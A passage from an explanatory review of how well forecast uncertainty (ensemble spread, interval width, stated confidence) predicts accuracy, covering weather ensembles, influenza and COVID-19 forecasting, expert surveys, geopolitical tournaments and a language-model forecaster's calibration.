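Both forecasters have 50% coverage overall, but the width of the second forecaster's intervals does not indicate the size of the errors. A third forecaster with average errors of 14 for narrow intervals and 22 for wide ones would fall between these two. The narrow intervals would indicate greater accuracy, but they would contain only 31% of outcomes.

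Weather forecasters have studied this problem for decades, usually by running many simulations and measuring how much their results differ. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that a forecast is not necessarily reliable just because the average spread of its simulations matches its average error.

### Why the link is weak even for a perfect forecaster

A common test is to correlate the spread of each forecast with the size of its error. Even for a perfect forecaster, this correlation will be well below 1, because the spread describes how large errors tend to be, and a single error can be much smaller or larger than that. A very uncertain forecast can turn out almost exactly right by luck.

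If a forecast's errors are normal with standard deviation s, the size of the error is s × |z|, where z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Because z is independent of s, the covariance of s with the error's size is √(2/π) times the variance of s. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = √(2/π) × c / √(c² + 1 − 2/π),

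where c is the standard deviation of s divided by its mean. The correlation depends only on how much the forecaster's uncertainty varies:

| Variation in s (c) | Correlation for a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| No limit | 0.80 |

The first forecaster above has a c of 0.59, so the correlation is 0.56 even though every interval has the correct width.

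Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, trace the 0.80 limit to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer. They measure variation by the standard deviation of the logarithm of the spread, and give 0.3 to 0.5 as typical for weather ensembles. With those values, a perfect forecaster would have a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53. The limit also depends on how spread and error are measured. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, give a maximum of 1/√3, or 0.58, for the correlation between the variance and the squared error.

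A low correlation between spread and error can therefore mean that the forecaster is poor at judging uncertainty, or that the uncertainty hardly changes from one forecast to the next. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* recommends checking both whether the spread is related to the expected error and whether it varies enough to be worth producing.

Hopson and colleagues separate the two explanations by treating one randomly chosen simulation as the outcome, which shows how high the correlation would be if the ensemble were perfect. They applied this to ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra river basin. At one lead time the actual correlation was 0.33, against 0.68 for a perfect ensemble. At another it was 0.36, against 0.49. The actual correlations are nearly the same, but the second is much closer to that of a perfect ensemble.

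Another solution is to group forecasts by spread and compare the groups' average errors, since averaging largely cancels out the luck in single forecasts. Hopson and colleagues found that, for a perfect ensemble, the correlation between the groups' average spread and average error approached 1. In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) found that spread is likely to be most useful when it is unusually large or small. A test that compares only the narrowest and widest forecasts may find a difference that is hard to see among the rest.

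Small ensembles also weaken the measured link between spread and error. With ten simulations drawn from a normal distribution, the estimated variance is typically off by about 47%, compared with 10% for 200 simulations. Some forecasts then have a large spread only by chance, and their errors are smaller than that spread suggests. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examined ECMWF forecasts for several weeks ahead and found a weaker link than a perfect, infinitely large ensemble would show. Over about 85% of the area studied, the small number of simulations could fully explain the difference.

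### When width only reflects the number of cases

The link between narrower intervals and smaller errors can look too strong in epidemic forecasts, because both interval width and error tend to grow with the number of cases. A forecaster can therefore appear to know which forecasts are more accurate just by giving wider intervals for larger places.

Suppose a forecaster expects 50 admissions in a small county, with a 50% interval of 40 to 60, and 1,000 in a large city, with a 50% interval of 900 to 1,100. Over many weeks like this, the average error is 5 admissions in the county and 150 in the city, so the narrower interval has the smaller error when both are measured in admissions. Relative to the size of the forecasts, though, the forecaster is more confident about the city (±10%, compared with ±20% for the county) but less accurate there (an average error of 15%, compared with 10%).

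The same thing happens over time in a single place, because both intervals and errors grow as a wave rises. To remove this effect, an analyst can measure width as the logarithm of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit, and error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale for similar reasons.

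Hopson and colleagues suggest a further check, which is to compare an ensemble with a simpler forecast. For Brahmaputra rainfall, they built one whose uncertainty depended only on the amount of rain predicted. When they grouped forecasts by spread, the simpler forecast did slightly better than ECMWF's ensemble at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones. So at short lead times, the disagreement among the ensemble's simulations added nothing to what a user could have worked out from the amount of rain predicted.

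The forecast horizon has a similar effect. Forecasts for four weeks ahead usually have wider intervals and larger errors than forecasts for next week, so comparing the two mostly shows that next week is easier to predict. A fair test compares forecasts with the same horizon.

Forecasts of an epidemic's peak week avoid the first of these problems because their spread and error are both measured in weeks. Much of the evidence on epidemics concerns such forecasts.

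### From New York to 108 cities

A group at Columbia University led by Jeffrey Shaman has tested the relation between spread and accuracy in influenza forecasts since 2012. The group uses a simple model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. It runs hundreds of simulations with different assumptions, such as how many people are susceptible and how contagious the virus is. Each week, a statistical method called a filter adjusts the simulations to fit the latest surveillance data. Each simulation then runs to the end of the season and predicts a peak week. The variance of these peak weeks is the ensemble spread.

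Shaman and Alicia Karspeck first tested the system on past influenza seasons in New York City. The review *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast* reports that the test covered 2003 to 2008 and that the system could predict the peak about seven weeks ahead. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the simulations agreed more closely. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *This Week's Forecast*, Shaman cautioned that success in New York did not guarantee success elsewhere.

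The group tested the system in real time in 108 US cities during the 2012–13 season. To convert spread into a probability, it first made retrospective forecasts for 115 cities over seven earlier seasons. It sorted these into categories by spread and by how far ahead the predicted peak was, then calculated how often the forecasts in each category came within a week of the actual peak. It used the resulting table to look up the expected accuracy of each new forecast. In late November 2012, for example, it forecast a peak in Chicago in three weeks with 40–50% confidence, and one in Los Angeles in five weeks with 20–30% confidence.

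The group recorded its forecasts during the season. *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2013) presents forecasts made on January 11, using data up to January 5. Most of the cities peaked between the weeks of January 6 and January 20, after the data ended.

Over the season, the share of forecasts within a week of the actual peak rose from 19% to 74%. For all cities together, the look-up table was a fair guide to accuracy, with some large exceptions:

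| Predicted peak | Accuracy compared with the table |
|---|---|
| 1–3 weeks ahead | Lower for the tightest and the loosest ensembles, higher for most in between |
| 4–6 weeks ahead | Close to the table |
| 7–9 weeks ahead | Much higher |
| Already past | Mostly lower |

The shortfall among the tightest ensembles matters most because the group had the most confidence in these forecasts at that lead time. Forecasts that the peak had passed often failed because reported influenza kept rising. The group attributed this partly to Google Flu Trends, which estimated illness from internet searches. Heavy media coverage seems to have inflated its estimates that January.

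Results for single cities were much less consistent. In the seven earlier seasons, spread was strongly related to accuracy in Chicago but not in Seattle. In 2012–13, forecasts of a peak one to three weeks ahead failed in Chicago, while narrow forecasts in Seattle did better than expected. Shaman said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *First Real-Time Flu Forecast Successful* that the system had predicted past influenza in Chicago very well but did a "terrible job" there that year.

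Even in New York, the earlier relation between spread and accuracy disappeared from the retrospective forecasts when the group switched to a measure of influenza that also used laboratory tests. In 2012–13, the city's forecasts of a peak one to three weeks ahead were more accurate than expected from any of the tables.

The national table was a better guide than tables for regions or single cities. One likely reason is that each city had only seven peaks in seven seasons, too few for a reliable table. The national match is encouraging because the group made the forecasts before it knew the outcomes, but it covers only one season, in which many cities peaked within a few weeks of one another.

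### Variance or agreement

Variance can be a poor measure of how much simulations disagree. Suppose 95 of 100 simulations put the peak in week 5 and the other five put it in week 25. The variance is 19, even though almost all the simulations agree. If the 100 simulations are spread evenly over weeks 3 to 7, the variance is 2, although each week has only 20% of them. The first forecast would look much less certain if the two were ranked by variance.

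The Columbia group compared six filters on 565,500 retrospective forecasts in *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza*. For three of the filters, forecasts with lower variance were more accurate, even for peaks ten or more weeks ahead. For the other three, all particle filters, this was clear only up to three weeks ahead. The particle filters used 10,000 simulations, while the others used 300, and the group suspected that a few outliers were inflating the variance. When it instead measured the share of simulations that predicted the most common peak week, forecasts with a higher share were more accurate for all six filters, up to nine weeks ahead.

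Grimit and Mass found a similar difference in artificial forecasts from a perfect ensemble of 50 simulations. They sorted outcomes into ten categories and predicted whether each forecast would pick the right one. Predictions based on the share of simulations in the most common category improved the Brier score by 10% over always stating the average success rate, while predictions based on variance improved it by 2.5%. Variance worked better for predicting the size of an error. The Columbia group counts a forecast as right or wrong, so agreement among simulations on a week is a more natural measure than variance for its results.

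### Before and after the peak

Shaman and Kandula (2015), in *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions*, extended the work to 95 cities and 50 states over ten seasons. They counted a forecast of peak timing as right if it was within one week, and a forecast of peak size as right if it was within 25%. They gave each forecast an expected accuracy from look-up tables and compared the averages for right and wrong forecasts. Using spread as the measure of confidence, they got these results:

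| Forecasts | Right: average expected accuracy | Wrong: average expected accuracy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak timing, all | 63.33% | 33.16% | 30.17 |
| Peak timing, made before the peak | 33.54% | 24.92% | 8.62 |
| Peak size, all | 67.54% | 34.99% | 32.55 |
| Peak size, made before the peak | 31.43% | 28.04% | 3.39 |

For calibrated probabilities, this difference equals Murphy's resolution term divided by the uncertainty term. A difference of 30 points therefore means a Brier score about 30% lower than a forecaster would get by always stating the overall accuracy. Forecaster A in the earlier example had a difference of 12.7 points. The Columbia forecasts had a much larger difference than A when Shaman and Kandula pooled the whole season, but a smaller one before the peak.

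Most of the difference in the pooled results comes from when the forecasts were made. Once cases have been falling for several weeks, the timing and height of the peak are easy to determine, and the simulations give similar results. Before the peak, both are hard to predict, and the simulations' results differ more. Right forecasts therefore come mostly from late in the season, when expected accuracy is high, and wrong ones mostly from early in the season, when it is low.

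Pooling can produce a large difference even if confidence is uninformative within each period. Suppose a forecaster makes 500 forecasts before the peak, each with 30% confidence, and 500 after it, each with 90% confidence, and that 30% of the early forecasts and 90% of the late ones prove right. The average stated confidence is 75% for the 600 right forecasts and 37.5% for the 400 wrong ones. That difference of 37.5 points is larger than either of Shaman and Kandula's pooled results, but a hospital preparing for the peak could not use the stated confidence to tell a right early forecast from a wrong one.

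Shaman and Kandula had good reason to include the later forecasts, because nobody can be sure in real time that the peak has passed. A second, larger peak may follow, and the 2012–13 season showed how often a forecast that the peak is over can be wrong. Recognizing the end of the rise therefore takes skill, but it is less useful for planning extra beds than knowing which early forecasts to trust.

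Splitting the forecasts at the actual peak may also make the early ones look slightly worse than they were. If a forecast made before the peak puts the peak in the past, it is almost certain to be wrong, yet its expected accuracy will be high because most forecasts that put the peak in the past are right. All of these confident errors fall in the early group. There can't have been very many, since the wrong forecasts in that group had an average expected accuracy of only 25%. Still, it would be fairer to group forecasts by when they predict the peak, which users know at the time.

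Shaman and Kandula's main proposal was to add a second sign of confidence, the "streak", which is the number of consecutive weeks in which the forecast had stayed about the same. Combining the streak with spread increased the difference for peak timing from 30.2 to 32.6 points over all forecasts, and from 8.6 to 9.6 points for forecasts made before the peak. For peak size before the peak, the difference rose from 3.4 to 3.9 points. (The paper's text gives a lower figure, but its table is consistent with 3.9.) The streak by itself gave a difference of only 0.8 points for peak size before the peak, so a forecast that had stopped changing was only slightly more likely to be right about how high the peak would be.

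Even when the average difference is small, a minority of early forecasts can deserve considerably more trust than the rest. When the simulations agreed and the forecast had been stable, expected accuracy for peak timing reached 85% one to three weeks ahead and 62% four to six weeks ahead.

Shaman and Kandula also reported that the expected accuracies were well calibrated. In one group of peak-timing forecasts, for example, both the expected and the actual accuracy were about 60%. They tested the calibration by ten-fold cross-validation, building the tables from 90% of the forecasts, applying them to the other 10%, and repeating this until every forecast had been tested. They do not mention leaving whole seasons out of the tables.

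Each place and week had 80 nearly identical forecasts, from five runs of each of 16 combinations of model and filter. If the 10% held out for testing were chosen at random, about 72 of the 80 would have helped build the table used to judge the other eight. All 80 share the same outcome, so the test barely measured how well the tables would work in a new season. The tables have few categories, which limits how closely they can fit past outcomes, but the good calibration is weaker evidence than the real-time results from 2012–13. Holding out entire seasons would have been a stricter test.

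For the same reason, the paper's very small p-values (below one in a million) are not informative. With 145 places, ten seasons, 20 weeks and 80 versions, there could be up to 2.3 million forecasts. A test that treats them as independent will find almost any difference statistically significant, including one of 0.8 points.

### Other targets, diseases and countries

Later work by the group supports a relation between spread and accuracy for future peaks. *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* (Pei and Shaman, 2017) grouped forecasts for 95 US cities by whether the predicted peak was one to three, four to six or seven to nine weeks ahead. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the spread of predicted peak weeks was smaller, especially at short lead times. This held for peak timing, peak size and the total number of infections. Because the spread was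 measured in weeks, high case counts could not have produced this relation directly.

Pei and Shaman also narrowed the forecasts by correcting errors that the model tends to amplify. At lead times of one to six weeks, the corrected ensembles put more probability within a week of the actual peak. If narrowing had only made the system overconfident, that probability would have tended to fall.

In Hong Kong, influenza can spread at any time of year. Yang, Cowling and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong*, made retrospective forecasts for 1998 to 2013, during which they counted 44 epidemics of individual influenza types. They measured confidence as the share of simulations that agreed on the most common peak week. For peaks predicted one to three weeks ahead, 37% of all forecasts of peak timing were accurate to within a week. Accuracy rose with agreement, but the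 highest levels differed greatly by virus:

| Influenza type | Highest accuracy for peak timing | Highest accuracy for peak size |
|---|---|---|
| H3N2 | 93% | 89% |
| H1N1 | 43% | 45% |
| Influenza B | 53% | 68% |

The 93% applies to H3N2 forecasts in which 80–90% of the simulations agreed. There were only 16 H3N2 epidemics, and Yang and colleagues ran the system 100 times, so the group with the highest agreement could contain many forecasts of the same few easy epidemics. The table also shows why the same level of agreement may not mean the same accuracy for every virus. A single look-up table for all three types could overstate the accuracy of tight H1N1 forecasts.

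Reis and Shaman (2016), in *Retrospective Parameter Estimation and Forecast of Respiratory Syncytial Virus*, found a similar pattern for RSV in the United States over ten seasons. They grouped forecasts by lead time and compared accuracy with spread for the start of the epidemic, the timing and size of its peak, and the total number of cases. Accuracy generally rose as spread fell for all four targets.

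Part of the evidence on RSV is less independent than it looks. Reis and Shaman's 19 regions came from two overlapping maps of the same country, so they counted many infections twice. They also chose the system's settings after trying more than 600 combinations on the data they later forecast.

Case counts complicate the results for RSV peak size too. The system treats surveillance data as less precise when there are more cases, which could make its ensembles wider in large epidemics. But Reis and Shaman used a relative measure of accuracy, counting a forecast as right if it was within 25% of the actual peak. A large epidemic could therefore have a wide ensemble in absolute numbers and still be easy to predict to within 25%. Comparing absolute spread with relative accuracy in this way can make the relation between them look weaker than it is. Using absolute numbers for both can also mislead,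 because it can produce a spurious relation.

*Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries* (Kramer and Shaman, 2019) is the widest geographical test. In the 46 temperate countries, forecasts of peak timing generally became slightly less accurate as their spread increased. Forecasts of peak size showed this pattern only before the predicted peak. In Shaman and Kandula's results, by contrast, spread was least informative about peak size before the actual peak. The two studies covered different places and divided the season differently, so they do not directly contradict each other.

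In the 18 tropical countries, Kramer and Shaman found no clear relation between ensemble spread and accuracy for peak timing. The prediction intervals rarely contained the actual peak week, so agreement among the simulations was no reason to trust a forecast of timing. For peak size, however, accuracy fell substantially as the spread of the same ensembles increased, and the intervals seemed well calibrated.

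The tropical results are based on limited data. Few forecasts predicted a peak that was still to come, and some of the groups of forecasts compared may have had as few as ten. Kramer and Shaman suggest that surveillance data from many tropical countries may be noisier than Hong Kong's. Yang and colleagues also adapted their system to Hong Kong's irregular epidemics and forecast each influenza type separately, which made their forecasts more accurate.

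### What hub forecasts show indirectly

The forecasting hubs of the 2020s provide indirect evidence that intervals do not widen enough when errors grow. In the COVID-19 case forecasts that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% when cases were rising. Coverage would have stayed near 95% in every phase of a wave if the intervals had widened in proportion to the errors. If errors are roughly normal and centered on zero, 50% coverage means that they are 2.9 times as large as the intervals imply.

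FluSight's intervals came closer to widening as fast as errors grew with horizon. In 2022–23, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 86% of observed values one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. By the same calculation, errors were about 1.3 and 1.6 times as large as the intervals implied.

These averages do not show whether narrower forecasts were more accurate within a single phase and horizon. FluSight's 23 quantiles are enough to test this for hospital admissions. Each forecast's relative width is the ratio of its 75% quantile to its 25% quantile, and its relative error is the ratio of the outcome to its median.

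## How well people and language models judge their own forecasts

Most hub models calculate their intervals from simulations or past errors. Early in an outbreak, data are often too scarce for that, so agencies turn to experts, who have to judge how sure they are.

### Experts and the public in April 2020

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all of them between April 7 and 12, 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists. For each of four questions about the situation at the end of the year, respondents gave a best guess, then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

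| Question | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Public's median guess | Experts' ranges containing the outcome | Public's ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

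Both groups were overconfident, the public much more so. Numeracy explains only a little of the difference. Even among members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, only 10% to 27% of ranges contained the outcome.

The gap between the groups is more certain than exactly how overconfident they were. People who rely on the same information tend to be wrong together, so on any one question, nearly all the ranges of a well-calibrated group could miss. Four questions are too few to average this out, and these four overlap. Nobody had counted all UK infections, so Recchia and colleagues estimated the total by dividing the number of deaths by the estimated fatality rate, and those two figures were the outcomes of two other questions. They also note that asking for a best guess first may have made the ranges narrower.

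Still, the result fits a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 ranges from 27 studies, mostly of professionals answering questions in their own field. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, but in every study fewer than 90% of them did.

Recchia and colleagues did not compare narrow ranges with wide ones within either group, so their survey does not show whether more confident respondents made smaller errors. They cite work by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which the geopolitical experts whom the media and policymakers consulted more often were more overconfident. If this is also true of epidemics, the experts the public hears most often may be the most overconfident.

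### Pooling experts' forecasts

Combining experts' forecasts can produce better intervals than most of the experts would give alone. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of US infectious disease modelers from February to May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in an average week. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights to form a linear pool. The pool's 90% intervals for the number of reported cases at the end of the week contained the outcome all 13 times, even though its median was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys.

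McAndrew and Reich suggest that these intervals may have been too wide. But if the weeks were independent, even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ = 0.25). The pool's intervals were narrower, and at least one missed. According to Recchia and colleagues, its 80% interval for March 22 ran from 7,061 to 24,180 cases, and the actual number was 33,404.

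A pool can have good coverage even if all its members are overconfident, because its intervals also reflect how much they disagree. Suppose half the experts expect 10,000 to 20,000 cases and the other half expect 40,000 to 50,000, and each expert considers every number in their range equally likely. The pool's 90% interval runs from 11,000 to 49,000. An outcome of 30,000 cases would fall within that interval, although every expert had ruled it out.

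Pooling also removes the need to know in advance which experts to trust. The pooled forecast ranked in the better half of forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Giving more weight to experts with better past scores did not significantly improve the pooled forecast, because individuals' performance varied from survey to survey.

In early May 2020, the experts and forecasters on Metaculus both predicted US COVID-19 deaths for the year. CDC's eventual count was 379,705. Recchia and colleagues report the medians and 80% intervals, which are enough to calculate a simple weighted interval score (WIS):

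| Group | Median | 80% interval | WIS in deaths | WIS on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 256,000 | 118,000 to 1.2 million | 113,400 | 0.29 |
| Metaculus | 197,000 | 120,000 to 460,000 | 83,600 | 0.31 |

The Metaculus forecasters were more confident than the experts, but their median was further from the outcome. Their narrower interval gives them a better score when the forecasts are scored in deaths, while the experts score slightly better on the log scale. A single outcome can't show which group judged its own uncertainty better.

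### Experts' probabilities in an Ebola outbreak

For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) held 40 interviews with 15 experts during the 2018–2020 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The experts forecast how many cases individual health zones would report in the following month. For each zone, they placed 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, on ranges such as 2–4 cases. The researchers then calculated the probability the experts had given to at least 2, 6, 10 and 20 cases.

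Some of the experts' most confident forecasts were right and others were badly wrong. For December 2019, they gave the zone of Mabalako an average 82% chance of reaching the two-case threshold, and it had 38 cases. They gave Mandima 72%, and it had none. For January, they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. With 20 chips, however, an expert couldn't express a probability between 0% and 5%, so some may have thought that outcome very unlikely rather than impossible.

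The experts' combined forecasts did about as well as two mathematical models on the Brier score. Both the experts and the models scored better at higher case thresholds. Few zones reached 20 cases, and the uncertainty term in the Brier score is small for rare events, so the better scores do not mean that either group was better at judging the risk of a large outbreak. The models were less biased than the experts at the two-case threshold and tended to rank zones by risk better.

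### Metaculus and the winter of 2025–26

Five of Metaculus' most accurate forecasters contributed to its outlook for the 2025–26 respiratory season. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025), issued on November 24, forecasters predicted that influenza hospitalizations would peak at 9.7 per 100,000 people. In the *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026), issued after a rapid rise in cases, they had raised that forecast to 10.7 by January 8. They had also raised their estimate of the chance of a season of high or very high severity from about 32% to 44%. CDC later reported a peak of 13.3, so the two peak forecasts were 27% and 20% too low.

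Metaculus shows the 50% intervals for the peak as bars on a chart but doesn't give their limits as numbers. To contain 13.3, the interval had to extend at least 37% above the median in November and 24% above it in January. In the October forecast for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV combined, the upper limit was 20% above the median. Influenza intervals that also reached only 20% above the median would have missed both times, but intervals for a single disease may well have been wider. Even two misses would be weak evidence of overconfidence, since 50% intervals should miss half the time and both forecasts were for the same peak.

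The updates also show how stable the forecasts were. For 11 of the 12 quantities with a printed 50% interval in November and a new median in January, the new median was inside the November interval. The 12 quantities were vaccination coverage in nine groups, measles cases in 2026, and two measures of which influenza viruses were circulating. Calibrated 50% intervals should contain the revised median more than half the time, because a revision usually reflects only part of the information that will determine the outcome.

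In October, Metaculus described the measles forecast as stable since July. By January, the median for 2026 had almost tripled, from 721 to 2,088 cases, which was above the top of the October interval. The three months of little change had been a poor guide to whether the estimate would hold.

### Half a million geopolitical forecasts

Testing calibration properly takes forecasts of many unrelated events, which epidemics rarely provide. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) draws on a much larger record, from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. Moore and colleagues defined confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most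 likely.

The forecasters were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives 3%.) More confident forecasts were right more often, except at the top of the scale. Forecasts made with complete certainty, which were 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time, compared with 90% for those made with 95% confidence.

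Forecasting gets easier as a question's closing date approaches, so pooling early and late forecasts could exaggerate the link between confidence and accuracy, as it did for influenza peaks. Moore and colleagues therefore plotted calibration separately for each fifth of a question's duration. Confidence was close to accuracy throughout, although extremely confident forecasts made early did especially badly.

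They also randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training encouraged forecasters to consider how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions and beware of overconfidence.

| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
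| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training worked mostly by making people less confident, and teamwork mostly by making them more accurate. The benefit of training lasted through the year.

The tournament also tests whether it helps to add a confidence rating to a probability, as CDC did with "roughly 80% chance", "with low confidence". Besides giving probabilities, forecasters rated their own expertise on each question in the first two years. In the third, they rated their confidence in the forecast from "not at all" to "extremely". Moore and colleagues found that these ratings were not strongly related to accuracy, calibration or the Brier score, with similar results in all three years. The ratings therefore added little to the probabilities as a way to identify the better forecasts. They could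 still have been useful as a measure of stability, if forecasts with low ratings tended to change more.

### What carries over to epidemics

The tournament shows that people can state well-calibrated probabilities on difficult questions, but its forecasters had unusually good conditions. They received regular Brier scores, competed on leaderboards and could update their forecasts whenever they liked. The UK experts in April 2020 answered four questions once, with little incentive to be accurate. Someone who forecasts the peak of each influenza season gets feedback once a year.

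A gap of two or three percentage points is therefore too optimistic an estimate for experts' forecasts in a new epidemic. The benefit of training seems more likely to carry over, because Moore and colleagues found it in a randomized experiment with questions on many subjects. It also seems sensible to distrust claims of certainty in any field, especially when the outcome is far off.

Experts who expect close scrutiny may even be underconfident. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Mandel and Barnes that found systematic underconfidence in more than 3,500 geopolitical forecasts from intelligence analysts' reports. Mandel and Barnes thought one plausible reason was that analysts face much more pressure to justify their judgments than tournament forecasters do. Public health agencies may face similar pressure.

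These results concern the probability that a forecast is right. They don't directly apply to ratings of the evidence, such as GRADE's certainty levels in medicine or an intelligence analyst's "high confidence". Those ratings may instead indicate how well a judgment will hold up as evidence accumulates.

### PandemicLLM's confidence

Language models generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used these probabilities to forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations in the 50 US states. Its system, PandemicLLM, is Meta's LLaMA2 further trained for this task. Each prompt describes a state's population, health care, vaccination, public health policies and circulating variants in about 300 words. A separate neural network encodes the recent hospitalization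 figures, because language models handle long series of numbers poorly.

The model predicts one of five categories, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase", one or three weeks ahead. Du and colleagues trained and tuned it on data from January 2021 to September 2022, then tested it on the next 16 weeks. They compared it with several other methods, including a simple baseline called PrevTrend, which gives each category a probability equal to the share of states in it at the latest observation.

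| Forecaster | Right, 1 week | Brier score, 1 week | Right, 3 weeks | Brier score, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrevTrend | 47.1% | 0.660 | 34.3% | 0.761 |
| PandemicLLM, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 0.668 | 45.4% | 0.739 |
| PandemicLLM, 13 billion parameters | 56.0% | 0.634 | 46.4% | 0.695 |
| PandemicLLM, 70 billion parameters | 57.1% | 0.667 | 48.6% | 0.687 |

Du and colleagues define the model's confidence as the probability it assigns to its most likely category. When they kept only forecasts with a confidence of at least 0.85, the 13-billion-parameter version was right 73% of the time one week ahead and 64% three weeks ahead. Both figures are about 17 percentage points higher than its accuracy across all forecasts.

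However, the probabilities were too high. Every forecast in the high-confidence group had a stated chance of at least 85%, so at least 85% of them should have been right. The model was overconfident by at least 12 percentage points one week ahead and 21 three weeks ahead. Users could rank forecasts by the model's confidence, but would need to recalibrate it before using it as a probability.

Overconfidence would also explain why the Brier scores in the table are less impressive than the accuracy. One week ahead, the smallest and largest versions chose the right category much more often than PrevTrend did but had slightly worse Brier scores. The 13-billion-parameter version's Brier score was only 4% better than PrevTrend's.

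The link between confidence and accuracy may also partly reflect the phase of the epidemic. The test covers a single period in which hospitalizations fell in September and early October and rose from November. Du and colleagues report that the model was particularly good at identifying substantial decreases. If it was also most confident during the decline, the high-confidence group would include many forecasts from those easier weeks.

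In another test, Du and colleagues added information to the prompts about BQ.1, a variant that became dominant that autumn. The 13-billion-parameter version's confidence rose by 20% on average, and its error on one measure fell by 28%. The added confidence was therefore justified, though the test involved only one new variant. LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and a current model might be more accurate or better calibrated.

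### Output probabilities and confidence in words

PandemicLLM's confidence is an output probability, which researchers read directly from the model's calculations. Most chatbot users see only text and would have to ask the chatbot how sure it is, and its answer may be quite different from the output probability.

Suppose a language model has a 60% probability of generating "stable" as its forecast and a 40% probability of generating "increase". It answers "stable", and when the user asks how confident it is, it writes "90%". The "90%" is also generated text, and the model could have written "70%" or "fairly sure" instead. The way the model generates text does not force its stated confidence to match the 60%.

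Training also affects a model's probabilities and its written statements of confidence differently. Du and colleagues trained PandemicLLM to give the correct category as high a probability as possible, which amounts to optimizing the log score. Because that score is proper, the training favors calibrated probabilities on past data, although a model that fits those data too closely will be overconfident about new data. The training does not teach the model to describe its confidence accurately in words, because developers would have to score the written statements too.

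An output probability can also mislead when the model answers in its own words. If the model divides its probability between "admissions will rise" and "admissions will increase", each sentence has a low probability even if the model almost always predicts growth. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed set of categories.

Some forecasts from language models come without any stated confidence. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, tested forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations in 60 Pennsylvania counties. In the simplest version, they gave a model the previous eight weeks of figures and asked for a single number for the next week. These forecasts did not consistently beat simple statistical methods. Makkuni and Joshi describe a hybrid method, which feeds a language model's predictions into a statistical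 model, as better calibrated. But they assess forecasts by accuracy, bias and timing, not by whether stated probabilities match outcomes, which is what "calibrated" usually means.

Makkuni and Joshi ran the language model three times on each forecast to see how much its answers varied. Agreement between runs is a possible sign of confidence, distinct from both the output probability and a written statement of confidence. A model that always repeated last week's figure would give the same answer on every run but would be wrong every time admissions changed.

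## The record of CDC's low and moderate confidence statements

CDC has published an outlook for each respiratory season since 2023–24 and has usually stated how confident it was in its expectations. Three of those seasons are over, so readers can check whether the expectations it held with higher confidence came true more often.

### How CDC makes an outlook

CDC issues the outlook in August or September, before the season starts in October, and updates it during the winter. According to CDC's *Respiratory Disease Season Outlooks* (2024), the method combines expert judgment, historical data and modeling. In 2024, CDC consulted 19 experts from inside and outside the agency who specialized in the three diseases, modeling, surveillance or risk assessment. CDC also used their answers as inputs to its scenario model, so the experts' judgments and the model were not fully independent evidence.

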